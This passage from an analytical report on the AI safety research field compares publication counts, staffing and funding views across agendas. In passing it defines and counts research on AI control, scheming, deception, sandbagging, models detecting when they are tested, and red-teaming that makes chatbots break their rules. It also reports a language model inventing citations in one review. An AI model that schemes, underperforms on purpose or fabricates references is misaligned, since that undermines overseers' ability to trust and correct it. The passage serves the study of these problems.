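Research can also narrow when new papers cover many subjects but keep citing the same older papers, which a count of topics would miss. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans report that new papers in large fields rarely become highly cited and rarely disrupt existing work. If AI safety follows this pattern, a thousand more papers a year may do little to change its main ideas. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of time.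 A new field may try many directions, settle on a productive one, and only then grow large, in which case the concentration would be a fairly healthy cause of the growth. AI safety is young enough for either explanation to fit. One way to find out would be to track the share of the field's citations that goes to its hundred most cited papers each year.

Silva and Oduro's figures have several other limits. They deliberately defined safety narrowly, to cover the misuse of highly capable systems, loss of control over them, and catastrophic risk. Language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. When a model from a different family labelled a sample as a check, its topic group matched the original for 85 per cent of papers. Agreement on whether safety was one of a paper's main goals was much weaker, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most serious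 limit is that the data exclude preprints, workshop papers, journal articles and company reports, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work.

### Research outside the conferences

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers much of what the conferences leave out. Its compilers searched arXiv, two online forums, company publications and conference pages for work from the year to November 2025. They sorted about 800 links into research agendas, meaning lines of work that share a method, an aim or a group of people. Seventy-four agendas have at least one listed output, and the effective number of agendas is about 42 if each listing counts as one paper.

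That figure isn't comparable with 4.9, because the list of categories is much longer and the compilers sought out small agendas. The review is more useful for finding subjects that the conference data miss. It lists 22 outputs in one year on "control", the study of how to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Silva and Oduro found two papers on control in six years. The review's page on testing, *Evals* (2025), lists 13 outputs on deception, 7 on scheming (when a system secretly pursues its own goal) and 9 on deliberate underperformance. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception altogether.

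They report that control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for only 28 conference papers, or 1.3 per cent, although the field talks about these dangers most. The figure is correct for the conferences, but researchers mostly publish their work on these dangers elsewhere. The same is true of theory, for which the review lists 65 outputs under nine agendas.

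Arb Research acknowledges the review's weaknesses. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each agenda. Some outputs appear more than once. A member of one listed group also pointed out that three titles and a critique in the group's entry did not exist, probably because of a language model used in the processing. The review also can't show a trend. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but partly because the compilers searched harder. They also split and merged many agendas to suit the year, according to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website.

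Counting papers may understate how concentrated the field's staff are. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by the companies that make them, and lists 18 outputs for it. It lists six outputs for the "learning-theoretic agenda", an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which has about three people. Iterative alignment has three times as many outputs but more than 150 times as many staff. Companies have little reason to publish routine work, while theorists produce little besides papers, so paper counts make the field look more evenly staffed than it is.

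### Labels, lost problems and closed teams

The best check on labels would be an audit like GAO's, which went through nanotechnology safety projects one by one. The nearest equivalent for AI safety compares two classifications of the same papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and then a language model to sort papers from many of the conferences that Silva and Oduro covered. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27 per cent of these met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, while 31 per cent were about reliability, 32 per cent were general machine learning and 10 per cent were ethics.

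Roytburg and Miller, like many people in the field, count research on making any model robust as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most of it under reliability. Because of this difference, three-quarters of safety papers aren't necessarily mislabelled. The 32 per cent in general machine learning are more likely to have been relabelled as safety, or to be examples of the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues warned about. But some of these papers use "safe" in an older technical sense, for example to describe a learning method that avoids risky actions. The little evidence available suggests that relabelling is not increasing. Silva and Oduro report that papers in their safety class showed a stronger commitment to safety as the class grew.

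Reliability is also an example of the third sign. Distributional shift, in which a system operates in conditions unlike its training data, was one of the five problems listed by Amodei and colleagues in 2016. Research on this problem in ordinary image classifiers no longer counts as safety under Silva and Oduro's definition, which they took from AI companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks set out the dangers that would oblige a company to restrict a model, and most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Distributional shift has therefore partly dropped out of the definition, but research on it continues under another name, and there is no sign that it has lost support as a result.

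Silva and Oduro argue that these frameworks decide which tests researchers build, and so which research gets funded and published. Their own data make this doubtful, at least for the conferences. If the frameworks had that much influence, papers on dangerous capabilities and biological weapons should be common by now, but Silva and Oduro found only 12 in six years.

Agent foundations is a clearer loss. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organisations, three of which closed, all in 2024. One was MIRI's ten-person research group, whose closure left only eight of the list's 620 people in organisations devoted to agent foundations. The approach lost more than half its staff in a year when organisations pursuing other approaches were hiring.

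The other two closures were the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a group at New York University. The New York group's leader, Sam Bowman, now runs a team at Anthropic, so that closure was mainly a move from a university to a company. Of the fifteen listed organisations that opened in 2024, six work on interpretability and none on agent foundations. The list has errors, such as counting one organisation twice, and it leaves out theorists who work alone or in mathematics departments. These flaws are too small to explain the gap between the two fields.

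The fourth sign concerns which tools newcomers choose, and nobody has tracked this. The *Shallow review* lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and related methods, about a fifth of its 202 interpretability listings and more than for any other interpretability method. DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority that same year. They were evidently still popular, but they did not dominate interpretability, let alone the whole field.

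There is no figure for the sixth sign, a shift in funding calls from naming problems to naming methods. The 2015 grants were for "robust and beneficial" AI, which is an aim, whereas OpenAI favoured interpretability, a family of methods, in its 2023 grants. Two examples are too few to establish a trend. To measure one, somebody would have to read every major call since 2015, decide whether it names a problem or a method, and weight the results by funding. There are few enough calls that one person could do this in a few weeks.

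### Who checks the work

The best evidence for the last sign still comes from biomedicine, where outsiders publish more in a subfield after an eminent scientist dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found an average increase of 8.6 per cent across 452 deaths. The outsiders' articles were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited, so the newcomers brought work that other scientists valued and that might otherwise have appeared later or not at all.

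AI safety has prominent figures of its own, such as Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Jan Leike. There is no evidence that either has kept rivals out of the field, and both have helped many people enter it. But a proper test would compare how often outsiders and insiders win AI safety grants, and nobody has done this.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides an indirect measure of narrowing. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on the main claim, and found none. With so few papers, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and proposes a code of conduct in the same paper that would require such checks. A bigger problem is that a new paper is unlikely to cite a replication of its own results, and Navaie gives no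 comparable figure for other kinds of machine learning. A fairer test would be whether anyone had repeated the main experiment within two years of publication. Sparse autoencoders would pass that test easily, since other groups soon compared them with simpler tools.

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics, its closest neighbouring field. They collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within a single field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

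They also call the connection between the two sides fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes across. With random labels the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of the fragility comes from how researchers collaborate in general. The division is real but far from complete, since 51 per cent of authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields. Without figures for earlier years, nobody can say whether it is growing.

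### Four views on what to fund

These measures can show where research is concentrated, but people who accept all of them still disagree about what is missing. Four views have serious support, and each implies a different use for the next few million dollars.

Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety neglects the harm that AI already does, especially to Black people. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. Part of this is because Silva and Oduro assigned most research on social bias to ethics in advance. Their best evidence does not depend on that choice. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and other methods meant to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English, but the researchers described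 this as a problem of fairness. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. A measure that harms some of its users has failed as a safety measure, so it is hard to see why safety researchers should leave such findings to others.

People with this view also make what Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. They would fund audits of systems already in use, for example in hospitals or hiring, and studies with the people affected. They would also add discrimination to the dangers that require a company to act, as Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks already do.

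An audit can measure how often a system makes mistakes about different groups, so work on justice or inclusion can be concrete. Some engineers reply that calls for such work are too general to implement, which may be true of some manifestos. A better reply is that ethics researchers publish more than 1,200 papers a year at these conferences, so the work exists under another name. That is reassuring only if funding doesn't depend on the name. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, ruled out work on bias when it changed its name.

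The second view is that the field does too little research on its hardest theoretical problems. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that the model is safe in untested conditions, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. Navaie describes the task as gathering evidence for the absence of dangerous behaviour, which is harder than demonstrating an ability. Strong assurance about a system more capable than its testers would probably require a theory of when the system's goals stay the same as it learns or changes itself. Such a theory might also remain useful for later models, unlike most of today's red-teaming results.

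Theorists would fund secure posts for a few people over many years. If each post cost $200,000 a year, thirty would cost $6 million a year, about 15 per cent of what Coefficient Giving put into technical AI safety in 2025. CIFAR kept neural network research going with much less money.

MIRI had millions of dollars and about two decades, and concluded that its research would not succeed in time. This is weak evidence about what others could do, because MIRI was a single organisation with a distinctive approach. AI systems can now prove very difficult theorems, which should make some of this research easier. Someone still has to work out which theorem would make a system safe, and very few people are trying. Of the four views, this one best fits the strict sense of a neglected direction, because competent people thought the work promising and it has lost most of its organised support.

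The third view concerns methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents from technical, social and policy research all wanted to do more studies with people than they did. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and of participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had lost the grant for a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000. These are two people's figures, and the second is for an expensive study involving neuroscience, but a much smaller difference would still push a doctoral student towards computational work. Among Silva and Oduro's safety papers, only about 1 per cent studied people.

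Research on "explainable AI" shows why this could matter. Engineers spent years building tools that explained a model's decisions, assuming the explanations would help people use it well. When researchers later tested this, they found that explanations could make people trust the model too much and make worse decisions. Many safety plans depend on a similar assumption about the people who are supposed to read a model's reasoning or approve its actions. People with this view would fund trials of that kind of supervision, long interviews with users, and ethics review for non-profits that have none of their own. They would also fund shared groups of participants, so that each team did not have to recruit its own.

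The survey's participants volunteered, mostly through one conference for safety and ethics researchers, so they were probably more sympathetic than the field as a whole. Some interviewees criticised existing trials as badly designed. Companies also replace models so often that results can be out of date before they are published. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a study look more valid. These problems don't weaken the case for testing human supervision before companies rely on it, because people's habits of trust change much more slowly than models do.

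Supporters of the fourth view think concentration is right because time is short. By late 2025, according to Arb Research, the leaders of three large AI companies had given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for fully automating AI research. If the earlier dates are right, a theory that takes twenty years to develop will come too late, and so will a slow programme of interviews. Supporters therefore think researchers should study the systems that companies are building now, with methods that give results within months. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives much the same reason for the pragmatic approach to interpretability. A large group that shares methods can also check and improve results quickly, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Supporters would fund control, monitoring and tests for deception, and would put many more people inside the companies, where safety teams make up less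 than 5 per cent of staff.

This is a good argument for concentrating research, but on different subjects from those that dominate the conference data. On this view, control and scheming are among the most urgent subjects, but they have 16 of the 2,182 papers, while interpretability has 761. The informal literature fits the argument better, although even there red-teaming has more than twice as many listings as control. Much of the red-teaming looks for new ways to make a chatbot break its rules, and another method adds little when so many are already known.

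The argument also depends on a forecast, as the case for the breeder reactor did, and this forecast could be wrong too. The possibility of a short deadline should reduce spending on slow research without ending it. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that at least ten years remain should value a ten-year project at roughly 30 per cent of what it would otherwise be worth. That may well be enough to justify a theory programme that costs $6 million a year.
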